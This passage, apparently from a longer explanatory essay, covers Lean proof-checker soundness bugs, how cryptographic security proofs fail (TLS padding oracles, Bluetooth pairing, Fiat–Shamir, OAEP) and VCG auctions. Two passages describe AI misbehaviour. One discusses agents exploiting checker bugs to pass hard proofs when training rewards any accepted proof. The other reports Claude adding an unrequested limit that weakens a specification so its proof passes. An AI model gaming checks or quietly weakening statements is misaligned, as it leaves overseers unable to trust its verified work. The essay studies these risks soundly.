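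Comparator did not help with the second bug. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The disproof relied on a bug in how the kernel handles types. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "list", and the kernel should reject any expression whose parts don't fit together. When users define a new type by nesting it inside another, the kernel rewrites the definition in a simpler form. If the outer type had a parameter it never used, the rewriting removed that parameter before the kernel had checked it, so an attacker could put an expression there that the kernel should have rejected.

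An independent checker called nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier, so only users with an old version were at risk. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied this part of the design. The kernel's developers released a fix an hour after Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it. Lean's notes for the August release list one more bug that comparator would have missed, along with several less serious ones.

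The third false proof, in September, came from a flaw in Lean's compiled code, not its kernel. Lean defines each function in its logic and also compiles it into fast machine code, and the two are supposed to agree. The security company Trail of Bits found that they disagreed for a function that cuts pieces out of text. If someone asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole original. Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and accept the answer, so a user could prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines.

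Users can detect this trick by having Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Most proofs need only three standard axioms, and trusting the compiled code adds a fourth. This list would not have exposed the Collatz proof, which used no extra axioms, according to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 kernel type checking bypass via mismatched structure projections*. A careful user therefore needs both the list and a second checker, preferably one whose developers did not copy the first.

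As Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out, people have also found bugs like these in Isabelle, which seL4's developers used, and in many other proof assistants. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, gives two reasons why AI has made people more worried about them: AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people fear that an agent told to prove something difficult might exploit a bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. But exploiting bugs would be a natural thing for a system to learn if its training rewarded every proof the checker accepted.

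### How people came to trust 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper for humans to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

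The Lean community certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. One was con-leche, which Breitner had just finished and which comes with a proof of its own correctness. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and the checker nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran many of the same checks on other computers on the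 day of the announcement.

This is much stronger evidence than approval by a single checker. A false proof could have passed only if every one of these programs had a bug that let it through, including one that its author had proved correct. Mathematicians can therefore trust the result even if they take years to understand it.

### Does the difficulty move to the specification?

The Riemann hypothesis is also the easiest kind of case, because experts agreed on the statement and put it into Mathlib long before there was a proof. Programs rarely come with an agreed statement of what they should do. Kleppmann expects writing that specification to become the hard part as proofs get easier to produce, since people will still have to make sure that an AI proves the properties they care about. He regards this shift as progress, because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. As a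 shortcut, de Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and letting the AI prove that a fast one always gives the same answers.

People do have much less to read this way. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an AI release in which someone checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. *Why Lean?* (2026) reports an estimate that 95% to 99% of a typical Lean project needs no human review if the reader trusts the checker and Mathlib. For the Signal proofs, the share is above 99%. But that still leaves 26,000 lines to review, three times as many as in seL4's original C code, and a mistake in any of them could matter.

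The best evidence from working programmers comes from Category Labs, a company that builds the Monad blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record of payments, and Monad accepts payments before it has calculated everyone's latest balance. Its developers therefore wanted to prove that every accepted payment can still cover its fee when the system carries it out. In July 2025, they spent four person-weeks proving this for a model of the design. They now think AI agents could do more than 95% of the work and cut the time to under a week.

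The company's developers report that agents still often take days to prove something, and sometimes spend days trying to prove a property that is false. When explicitly asked for a counterexample, the same agents tend to find one immediately.

This makes a specification useful even before there is a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed a bug when reviewing Monad's code, though the bug had crashed a computer on Monad's test network. The developers then gave Claude a formal specification of the faulty function. Claude first sketched a bogus proof, but found the bug when they asked it to look for a counterexample. The company tried only a handful of bugs, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits de Moura's view that trying to prove a precise statement exposes wrong assumptions.

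A faster prover can't reveal a requirement that nobody has stated. Monad's developers proved that accepted payments could cover their fees, but an internal review later found that the system was cancelling some payments unnecessarily. They could have ruled this out by proving that the system cancels a payment only when a later fee might otherwise go unpaid, but they thought of that property only in hindsight. A faster prover would not have helped with IronFleet's duplicate requests either.

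An AI that writes both the statement and the proof can also weaken the statement to make the proof work. Claude added lean-zip's one-gigabyte limit for this reason, though nobody had asked for it. That limit was visible and harmless, but in a specification of 26,000 lines, a condition that excludes the difficult cases would be much easier to miss. The checker would still accept the proof because the weaker theorem is true, so someone other than the AI that wrote the proof has to read the statement.

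Describing the system's surroundings can take as much work as stating what the system should do. In *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, the verification company Galois complains that the field has dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of the C language, computer memory, parallel programs and the like, so people can rarely combine proofs from different projects. Galois sees this as the next bottleneck now that AI can supply plenty of proofs.

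Kleppmann seems mostly right that the difficulty is moving to writing specifications, but he may underestimate how much of it there will be. zlib has a written standard and a clear purpose. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme would like to prove things about how an AI system affects the world, and there is no comparable standard for how it should. de Moura notes that a specification for a medical device, a voting system or an AI safety monitor contains value judgements, and that somebody has to decide what "correct" means. Publishing the specification at least lets other people see that decision.

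## How do cryptographic schemes with security proofs get broken?

Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have had to decide what "correct" means for a system under attack. They do this with a security model, a formal description of what an attacker may see and do and what counts as a break. In the standard security model for digital signatures, which dates from 1984, the attacker can get a key's owner to sign any messages the attacker chooses, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message the owner has never signed.

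An outright proof that no fast attacker can win this game would prove that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find). Cryptographers therefore settle for a security reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem people believe is hard.

### How a reduction works

One of the simplest reductions is for a signature scheme called full domain hash, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway analysed in 1993. The scheme needs a function f that anyone can compute forwards but only Alice, who has a secret key, can compute backwards. The RSA cryptosystem provides one. It also needs a hash function h, which turns a message of any length into a number that looks random. Alice's signature on a message m is the number s for which f(s) = h(m). She finds s by computing f backwards from h(m), and anyone can check it by computing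 f(s).

Suppose someone has a program that forges Alice's signatures. The reduction uses this program to compute f backwards on a given number y, without Alice's key:

1. Run the program, and play the parts of Alice and the hash function whenever it asks for a signature or a hash.
2. When it asks for the hash of a message, choose a random x and answer f(x). This looks like any other hash. It also makes x a valid signature on that message, so if the program later asks Alice to sign it, the answer is x.
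3. For one hash request, picked at random beforehand, answer y instead.
4. If the program forges a signature s on that particular message, then f(s) = y, and s is the solution. Otherwise, start again.

If the program asks for q hashes, it picks the right message about once in every q runs, so computing f backwards this way takes about q times as long as one forgery. If nobody can compute f backwards in less than time T, then nobody can produce a forgery in much less than T/q.

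In the second step, the reduction makes up hash values as it goes along, but a real hash function is a public algorithm that attackers can run themselves. Bellare and Rogaway's proof therefore uses the random oracle model, in which everyone has to get hashes from a black box. The box returns a random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated.

### Seventeen years of padding

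TLS, formerly called SSL, protects the connection between a browser and a website. It encrypts each message and attaches a tag, computed from the message with a secret key, that lets the receiver detect any change. In *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, Krawczyk (2001) examined which step should come first. Encrypting the message and then computing the tag from the encrypted text is safe with any secure cipher and any secure tag. TLS computed the tag first and then encrypted, and Krawczyk showed that this order is not safe in general.

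Krawczyk's counterexample is a cipher that writes each 0 as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, at random, and then encrypts the result with a perfect cipher. An attacker who can't read the message can still flip both bits of a pair on its way to the receiver. If the pair was 01, it becomes 10, which still means 1, and the receiver accepts the message. If it was 00, it becomes 11, which isn't a valid code, and the receiver rejects the message. The attacker learns the original bit by seeing whether the receiver accepts the message.

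Krawczyk proved that the order was safe for the ciphers TLS actually used, including CBC mode, and concluded that existing implementations were safe too. He also warned that a harmless-looking encoding step before encryption could invalidate this result.

TLS had such a step. CBC mode encrypts text in blocks, typically of 16 bytes, so the sender has to pad the last block to the right length. The final byte gives the number of padding bytes before it, and all of them have the same value, so a message may end in 0, in 1 1, in 2 2 2 and so on. As Koblitz and Menezes point out, Krawczyk's proof left out the padding. (It also assumed a new random starting value for each packet. TLS 1.0 reused the end of the previous packet, which Duong and Rizzo exploited ten years later in an attack called BEAST.)

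The padding matters because of how CBC mode decrypts. The receiver decrypts a block and then XORs the result with the previous encrypted block, which flips each bit of the result where the encrypted block has a 1. So if an attacker flips some bits in one encrypted block, the same bits flip in the decrypted text of the next.

To find the last byte p of a block, the attacker puts that block at the end of a message and XORs a guess g into the last byte of the block before it. When the server decrypts the message, the last byte, where the padding should end, becomes p XOR g. If the guess is right, this byte is 0, which is valid padding. Otherwise, the padding is almost always invalid. Finding one byte takes at most 256 guesses. Once the attacker knows p, they can set the last byte to 1, guess the byte before it until the text ends in 1 1, and then continue leftwards. A 16-byte block takes at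 most 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2<sup>128</sup> to guess the whole block at once.

The server rejects nearly all of these messages because the tag is wrong. But ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) explains that the attack still works if the attacker can tell that the padding check succeeded before the tag check failed. Serge Vaudenay described this attack, known as a padding oracle attack, in 2002, and the next year he and three colleagues carried it out against TLS by timing the server's replies. The server replied sooner when the padding was bad, because it stopped without checking the tag. The order that Krawczyk had recommended would have prevented this, since the server would have rejected the altered message before looking at the padding.

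The designers of TLS kept their order of operations but reduced the timing difference. From version 1.1, in 2006, a server that found bad padding was supposed to act as if there were no padding and check the tag anyway. People thought the remaining timing difference was too small to exploit. In 2011, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved the new design secure in a model that included the padding. Their proof explicitly assumed that the attacker could not tell why a message was rejected.

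Two years later one of the three helped show that real servers did not meet this condition. The attack in *Lucky Thirteen*, by AlFardan and Paterson, depends on a coincidence in the lengths of the data being hashed. To compute the usual tag, the server feeds the message and 13 bytes of header into a hash function, which needs an extra round of work if the total is more than 55 bytes. The attacker sends 64 encrypted bytes, and the server treats 20 of them as the tag. If the padding is bad, the server assumes there is none and hashes 44 + 13 = 57 bytes. If there is one byte of padding, it hashes 56. If there are two or more, it hashes at most 55 and skips the extra round, which saves a few hundred processor cycles.

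The attacker therefore has to guess two bytes at once, with 65,536 possible combinations. Other network delays are much larger than the one the attacker is looking for, so every guess needs many measurements. According to AlFardan and Paterson, an attacker using a computer on the server's local network needs about 2<sup>23</sup> (8.4 million) connections to recover one block with the simplest version of the attack, and every connection must carry the same secret in the same place. They did not consider this a significant danger to ordinary users, though they expected such attacks to improve.

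They also wrote that their attack did not contradict the 2011 proof but would "relativize" how far it applied in practice. Koblitz and Menezes read this as an admission that the proof does not apply in practice. That is accurate for the servers of the time but harsh as a judgment of the proof, which had identified the exact property an attacker should test. Krawczyk's paper had not pointed its readers to the padding in this way.

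In 2014, an extension allowed TLS to encrypt first and then compute the authentication tag. That same year, researchers found another padding attack, POODLE, against SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS. TLS 1.3 (2018) dropped CBC mode and allows only ciphers that encrypt and authenticate in a single operation.

Theorists have tried to avoid this cycle with models that cover everything a device might leak, including timing and power consumption. A typical theorem says that a scheme stays secure as long as the attacker learns no more than a set amount, for example half the bits of the key. Koblitz and Menezes reply that no engineer can confirm that a real device stays below such a limit. They add that the schemes designed to satisfy these theorems are slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit. They think side channels need practical countermeasures, chosen case by case.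 The history of TLS mostly supports them, although the 2006 countermeasure, which was also practical, failed.

### The missing coordinate in Bluetooth

When a phone pairs with a headset or a car, the two devices have to agree on a secret key over the air, where anybody can listen. Bluetooth does this with points on an elliptic curve, an idea that Koblitz and Victor Miller introduced in the 1980s. The curve consists of the pairs (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime, and there is a rule for adding two points to get a third. Both devices start from the same public point P. One generates a secret number k and sends kP, the sum of k copies of P. The other generates m and sends mP. Each multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, so both get kmP. An eavesdropper sees kP and mP but has no practical way to work out k or m.

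An attacker between the devices could replace both points with others. To prevent this, each device shows a six-digit number computed from the points it sent and received, and the user confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this method is secure.

Nine years later, *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* (Biham and Neumann) described an attack that worked on most Bluetooth devices then available. The standard computes the six-digit number from the x-coordinates alone. The attacker changes both y-coordinates to 0 and leaves both x-coordinates unchanged, so the numbers on the screens still match.

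The devices then calculate with points that are not on the curve. They don't detect this because the formulas for adding points never use the number b, so the same formulas work for a point (x, 0) on another curve with a different b. On that curve the point is its own mirror image in the horizontal axis, and adding a point to its mirror image gives the "point at infinity", which acts as zero. Repeatedly adding such a point Q to itself therefore gives Q, zero, Q, zero and so on, and a device with any even secret number ends up with zero.

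Both secret numbers are even a quarter of the time. The devices then agree on a key that the attacker also knows, and the attacker can decrypt everything they send. In the other cases pairing fails. A more active version of the attack, in which the attacker also alters later messages and continues to relay the conversation, works half the time. (Biham and Neumann tested the attack with a modified Bluetooth adapter that altered the points itself. Doing it over the air takes more equipment, but they did not think this would protect anyone for long.)

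Lindell's proof treated the points as elements of an abstract group, which have no coordinates, so the six-digit number in the proof depended on the whole point. In that version, the two screens would disagree about 999,999 times in a million. The proof therefore covered a slightly better protocol than the one in people's phones. Fischlin and Sanina found a second mismatch in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*. Lindell assumed that devices choose a new secret number for each pairing and relied on this to identify which two devices had paired, but the standard allows them to reuse a number several times.

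Checking that each point satisfies the equation of the curve would have stopped the attack. The standard recommended but did not require some protection against invalid points, and it listed this check as one of three options. Most manufacturers chose instead to replace their secret numbers regularly, which doesn't prevent the attack because it works with any even secret number. Qualcomm, Broadcom, Intel and Google all had to issue fixes.

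Proofs about a single pairing method also can't cover attacks that combine two. In one method, the user compares six-digit numbers shown on the two devices. In another, the user types a six-digit number shown on one device into the other. In an attack by von Tschirschnitz and colleagues, the attacker pairs with one device by the first method and with the other by the second, and the user types the number shown on the first device into the second. Both devices are then connected to the attacker, even though each method worked as designed.

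### Assumptions that nobody had tested

The Bluetooth and TLS attacks worked without solving the hard problem behind the scheme, but sometimes the problem itself turns out to be easy. Nobody has found a fast way to factor numbers of the size that RSA uses on ordinary computers, although many people have tried for decades. Their failure is the main evidence that factoring is hard, and a problem that a designer invented last year has no such evidence.

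Multilinear maps are the best-known example. Suppose N people want to agree on a key, and each can send only one message. Each publishes an encoding of a secret number. A multilinear map would let anyone multiply up to N − 1 encoded numbers without decoding them. Each person multiplies the other N − 1 encodings together and then by their own secret number, so everyone gets the same encoded product of all N numbers. An outsider, who knows none of the secret numbers, would have to multiply all N encodings, one more than the map allows.

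Garg, Gentry and Halevi published the first plausible construction in 2013, and cryptographers soon used it for much more than keys, including indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it without learning how it works. The security proofs assumed that an outsider can't tell the encoded product from a random value. Koblitz and Menezes list four versions of this assumption, each proposed for a different construction, and four papers that showed them to be false. The attacks also broke several obfuscation schemes.

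For the key exchange, the assumption is little more than that the key exchange is secure. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai warned that cryptography might reach a point where "the underlying assumption is that the scheme itself is secure", and a proof would then add nothing. Koblitz and Menezes argue that few people try to solve the obscure problems used in proofs, because a year of work may only discredit one proof without breaking the scheme, and the scheme's designers can quickly publish another proof based on a slightly different problem. The problem then appears hard because hardly anyone has looked at it. In one case where people did look, they recovered an encryption scheme's secret key in five minutes for one recommended setting and 30 minutes for another, although its designers had claimed that breaking it would take at least 2<sup>80</sup> steps.

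Work that relies on doubtful assumptions can still be worthwhile. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed indistinguishability obfuscation from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for much longer. They might not have tried if earlier attempts hadn't shown how useful it would be.

### When the random function has code

The full domain hash proof uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a black box. Everyone knows this assumption is false, since a real hash function is a short program. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure in this model but insecure with every real hash function. They designed these schemes to fail, and nobody would have used them. Koblitz and Menezes wrote in 2019 that more than two decades of research had produced only contrived failures of this kind, and that the model was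 relatively harmless.

In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard proof system used in practice. Such a system lets a prover convince a verifier that a long computation gave a certain result, without the verifier having to repeat it. Blockchain developers like these systems because thousands of computers would otherwise have to redo the same work.

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks random questions that the prover can't predict. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover instead computes each question by hashing everything they have committed to so far, and then answers it. Anyone can check the questions and answers later. If the hash function is a random oracle, these questions are as unpredictable as the verifier's.

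In a simplified version of the attack, a program outputs two numbers, u and v, and the prover claims that both are 0. The verifier picks a random r and checks only that u + r × v = 0. (With millions of outputs, a combined check like this saves a lot of time.) If u and v are not both 0, at most one value of r passes the check, so a cheating prover is very unlikely to succeed. But with the Fiat–Shamir transform, r is the output of a hash function, which a malicious program can compute in advance. The program can then output u = −r and v = 1, so that u + r × v = −r + r = 0, and the verifier accepts a false claim. This attack wouldn't work if r came from a random oracle, because a random oracle has no code that the program could copy.

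Khovratovich and colleagues found such a program for every hash function. They also showed how to turn any program into one that always behaves the same way but lets the prover "prove" any false result chosen in advance. A user who checks only what the program computes would therefore not be safe.

*How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), by the cryptographer Matthew Green on Cryptography Engineering, introduces the result with the idea that ideal models are "bogus" and can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on Schneier on Security, describes the new situations as slightly less weird than the old ones but still highly contrived, and predicts that no practical attacks will follow. The attack requires a malicious program, so it poses little risk to a company that only proves things about its own fixed program and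 more to a service that accepts programs from strangers. Koblitz and Menezes can no longer say that all the failures come from protocols built to fail, though the attack does not affect full domain hash signatures.

Their other argument for the model, that avoiding random oracles can make a scheme worse, still seems good. Suppose Bob enters an online lottery by signing a number, and wins. He uses a signature scheme that Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin designed to be provably secure without random oracles. His public key consists of two numbers, n and t, and his signature s on a message with hash h is valid if s<sup>h</sup> leaves the remainder t when divided by n. A thief can choose a different n, calculate the remainder when the same s<sup>h</sup> is divided by it, and publish these two numbers as their own key. Bob's signature is then also valid under the thief's key, so the thief can claim the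 prize. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent, whose proofs do use random oracles, resist this attack.

The 1984 model of a secure signature doesn't rule out a thief claiming Bob's signature as his own, because the thief has not forged anything in Bob's name. People thought of digital signatures as a replacement for ink, so they had no reason to worry about this kind of theft. In 2015 researchers found an attack of the same type on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It would have let an attacker get a certificate for any website. The developers changed the protocol before anyone used it.

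### A hole in the proof of OAEP

A proof can also be wrong. A well-known example is the security proof for OAEP, a way of preparing a message for RSA encryption that Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt messages in the older format, which had no such proof, by sending a server about a million altered messages and noting which ones it rejected as badly formatted. This gave people a good reason to want a format with a proof, and OAEP was soon added to the RSA standard.

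To encrypt a message m, OAEP adds a row of zeros and picks a random number r. It then uses two hash functions, G and H, to compute two halves:

s = (m followed by zeros) XOR G(r)

t = r XOR H(s)

The sender encrypts both halves together with a function f, such as RSA. The receiver inverts f to get s and t, computes r as t XOR H(s), and uses G(r) to recover the message. If the zeros are missing, the receiver rejects it.

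Bellare and Rogaway considered an attacker who wants to read one encrypted message and can have any other decrypted. They argued that these decryptions wouldn't help, because an attacker who hasn't asked for the hash G(r) could produce the zeros only by luck, and one who has asked for it already knows what the submitted message will decrypt to.

Victor Shoup noticed in 2001 that the attacker might instead be able to make a new message with the same r as the target message, without ever learning r. Suppose that f leaves s readable and lets people XOR changes into t without knowing t. The attacker XORs a pattern into the message part of s to get s′, then XORs both H(s) and H(s′) into t. The receiver computes the same r as before, finds the zeros in place and returns the original message XORed with the pattern, which the attacker removes to recover the secret.

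Nobody used an f like that, but the theorem was supposed to hold for every f that is hard to compute backwards. Shoup showed that no reduction of the usual kind could prove it. Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern then repaired the result for RSA. The attacker in Shoup's example has to know s to compute H(s), and they proved that anyone who can recover s from an RSA encryption can also recover t, and so compute RSA backwards. OAEP with RSA is therefore secure in the random oracle model if RSA is hard to compute backwards, and its users didn't have to change anything. The new reduction has to run the attacker twice, so its guarantee is quantitatively weaker.

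The proceedings of the CRYPTO 2001 conference contain Shoup's discovery, the repair and Krawczyk's paper on TLS. They also contain James Manger's attack on OAEP itself, which works if a server reveals the stage at which decryption failed.

The error in OAEP's proof lasted seven years in one of the best-known papers in the field. Koblitz and Menezes list the proof first among ten major security proofs that turned out to be flawed, seven of which had appeared at the two most prestigious cryptography conferences. Some flawed proofs had worse consequences than OAEP's. OCB2, a method of encrypting and authenticating messages, was published in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but in 2018 researchers found practical attacks on it. Koblitz and Menezes blame the way cryptographers publish, since authors write to conference deadlines and put their proofs in appendices, which reviewers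 don't have to read.

A proof checker should catch this kind of mistake, since the step that Shoup questioned does not follow from the ones before it. Gilles Barthe and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof of OAEP in 2011. But the model behind an automated proof can leave out the same things as the model behind a handwritten one. Koblitz and Menezes are less hopeful about automated tools in general, partly because of TLS 1.3. Several groups, some using automatic tools, had analysed the protocol's option for two parties who already share a key. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron found that an attacker could reflect a party's own messages back and mislead it about whom it was talking to.

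### How much work does the proof guarantee?

Suppose that the best method for computing f backwards takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which cryptographers call 128-bit security. In the reduction for full domain hash signatures, computing f backwards takes about q times as long as forging a signature, where q is the number of hashes the attacker asks for. Attackers can compute hashes on their own computers, so q can be large. If it is 2<sup>60</sup>, then

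forging time × 2<sup>60</sup> ≥ 2<sup>128</sup>, so forging time ≥ 2<sup>68</sup>

Someone who chose a key for 128-bit security because the scheme was "provably secure" has a proof of only 68-bit security. A million computers that each perform a billion steps per second would take about ten quadrillion years to perform 2<sup>128</sup> steps, but only three and a half days to perform 2<sup>68</sup>.

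Cryptographers call the lost factor a tightness gap. One way to deal with it is to find a proof that loses less. For RSA, Jean-Sébastien Coron found one in which the factor is the number of signatures the attacker can obtain, not the number of hashes. If Alice signs at most 2<sup>30</sup> messages, about a billion, the guarantee rises to 2<sup>98</sup> steps. The other way is to use a larger key. To guarantee 2<sup>128</sup> steps after losing a factor of 2<sup>60</sup>, f has to withstand 2<sup>188</sup> steps, which by the usual tables lengthens an RSA key from about 3,000 bits to over 7,000. Koblitz and Menezes complain that standards bodies generally do neither and recommend key sizes as if the gap didn't exist.

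This may be harmless. Nobody knows a way to forge full domain hash signatures in 2<sup>68</sup> steps, and the gap may be a weakness only in the proof. But sometimes the scheme is weaker too. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS proved that it becomes secure as its keys grow, but the proof did not establish how large the keys should be. They chose a size for 128-bit security based on the best attacks on the underlying problem. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha found a way to forge signatures in about 2<sup>95</sup> steps, some eight billion times fewer than the intended 2<sup>128</sup>. The theorem was still true, because it did not guarantee security at any particular key size.

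A security theorem can turn out to guarantee nothing when actual values are put into it. Some cryptographers had concluded from a theorem that a certain random number generator could safely produce nine bits per step with a 768-bit key. Koblitz and Menezes put these values into the best exact versions of the theorem available. One version guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number, which rules out every possible attacker, so the theorem gave no assurance that the generator was safe at that setting.

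The new post-quantum standard ML-KEM, which libcrux implements, is based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice schemes are popular partly because Oded Regev proved that solving typical examples of one problem is at least as hard as solving the hardest examples of another. His proof converts any method for solving the typical examples into a method for solving the hardest ones, but according to Koblitz and Menezes, the converted method takes 2<sup>504</sup> times as many steps for one reasonable choice of sizes. Even if the hardest examples took 2<sup>504</sup> steps, the theorem would guarantee only that solving the typical ones takes at least one step.

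Chris Peikert, who works on lattices, defends these reductions as protection against the unexpected weaknesses that often turn up in schemes without them. This seems like good design advice, because the theorem shows that choosing random examples doesn't accidentally select easy ones, at least for large enough keys. The theorem doesn't determine which key size to use, so people choose one based on the fastest known attacks, as they did before there were proofs.

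### The dispute over provable security

In 1998 Shoup wrote that a security proof rules out all shortcuts, even those nobody has imagined yet, leaving only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem. Period." Three years later he found a flaw in the security proof of OAEP. Koblitz and Menezes quote the passage and add that history has proved him wrong "again and again".

Koblitz and Menezes began publishing their criticism in 2004, and many cryptographers took it badly. Goldreich answered in 2006 with *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, an essay that accused them of misunderstanding the theory and rejecting scientific progress. Goldreich credits rigorous definitions and proofs with turning cryptography from an art into a science, as do Jonathan Katz and Lindell in their textbook. Before that, designers would publish a cipher, patch it when somebody broke it, and hope the patch held.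 Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to dismiss cryptographers' proofs for not meeting the standards of pure mathematics, and Koblitz and Menezes agree with him on this point.

Defenders of security proofs have good evidence. Bleichenbacher's attack broke a format that had no proof, while the format with a proof survived even after its proof was found to be wrong. Krawczyk proved in 2001 which order of encryption and authentication is safe, and TLS would have avoided most of its padding attacks by using that order. Proofs also help during design. If a designer can't get a reduction to work, the obstacle may be a real attack, and changing the scheme can both prevent the attack and make the reduction work.

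The same habit can lead a designer to remove a useful safeguard, as Krawczyk did in 2005. MQV, an older method for agreeing on keys, checked the other party's public key to prevent a known attack. Krawczyk designed a faster version with a security proof and left out the check because the proof didn't seem to need it. Menezes, who co-invented MQV and so had a motive to look, then found mistakes in the proof, and some versions of the new method were open to the attack that the check had prevented. Koblitz and Menezes now recommend keeping such checks as a safety margin even when no theorem requires them.

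It is hard to estimate how often proofs fail, because Koblitz and Menezes collect failures and nobody has made a similar collection of proved schemes that have gone unbroken for twenty years. Their examples refute Shoup's claim, but they don't show that designers would do better without proofs, and Koblitz and Menezes don't argue that they would.

Some recent work comes close to claiming only what its theorem supports. Fischlin and Sanina concluded from the known attacks that the full set of Bluetooth pairing methods is not secure in the usual sense, so nobody can prove that it is. They looked for the strongest statement that is true of the real standard, and proved that if no attacker interferes while two devices pair for the first time, their later connections are safe, provided the devices have older and weaker modes switched off. This guarantee is much weaker than Lindell's, but a user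 can act on it by pairing a new headset at home rather than in an airport.

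## Why are auctions and matching systems rarely run as the theory prescribes?

Cryptographers assume that a system's users are honest and that the attacker is someone else. In an auction, every bidder has a reason to lie, because a bidder who admits how much a painting is worth to them may have to pay that much. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead to a good outcome even when people have private information and their own interests. Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism, and they call it strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting what they want.

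*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) traces the practical side of the field to the 1990s, when economists designed auctions for radio spectrum and reformed the system that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs. They have since worked on school places, food banks and electricity, but hardly anyone has run the field's most admired auction in its full form.

### How an auction can reward honesty

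William Vickrey published the simplest version in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid for one item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8.

In this auction, your bid determines whether you win, but not the price you pay. Suppose the item is worth 10 to you. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then you win but pay too much. Bidding 7 changes it only if the highest rival bid is between 7 and 10, and then you miss the chance to buy the item for less than it is worth to you. So your best bid is 10, whatever the others do.

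Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the 1970s, and the result is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. It can sell many different items at once. Each bidder reports a value for every combination of items, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder then pays for the harm that their presence does to the others:

payment = the most the others could have got without this bidder − what the others get now

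Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give a short proof that honesty is still the best policy. A bidder's profit is the value of what they win minus the payment, so

profit = own value + what the others get now − the most the others could have got without this bidder

The bidder's report cannot change the last term, so the bidder wants the sum of the first two to be as large as possible. The auctioneer maximises exactly that sum if the bidder reports honestly and may maximise a different one if not, so the bidder cannot gain by lying. If everyone is honest, the items also go to the people who value them most, which economists call an efficient outcome.

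A second theorem shows that, under mild conditions, VCG is the only mechanism of this kind that is strategy-proof, is always efficient and charges losing bidders nothing. Designers who want different prices therefore have to give up at least one of these properties.

### Two licences for nothing

There are good reasons to dislike the prices. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a government sells two spectrum licences to three bidders. The first would pay $2 billion for the pair but doesn't want just one. The second and third each want only one licence and would each pay $2 billion for it.

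The auctioneer gives one licence each to the second and third bidders, for a total value of $4 billion. The second bidder pays nothing because its presence doesn't reduce the value the others get, which is $2 billion with or without it. The same reasoning applies to the third bidder. The government therefore gives away both licences, although somebody was willing to pay $2 billion for them. Adding the third bidder reduces the government's revenue from $2 billion to zero.

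Now suppose that a single licence is worth only $0.5 billion to each of the two small bidders. If everyone bids honestly, the big bidder wins both licences and pays $1 billion. But if the small bidders both bid $2 billion, the auctioneer sees the same bids as before and again gives each of them a licence for nothing. Each then makes a profit of $0.5 billion from an auction they should have lost.

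The theorem still holds, because it rules out only gains from lying alone. If one small bidder lies and the other doesn't, the liar pays $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion. To gain by lying, the two must cooperate or be the same bidder. A company that wants both licences could register under two names and bid $2 billion under each.

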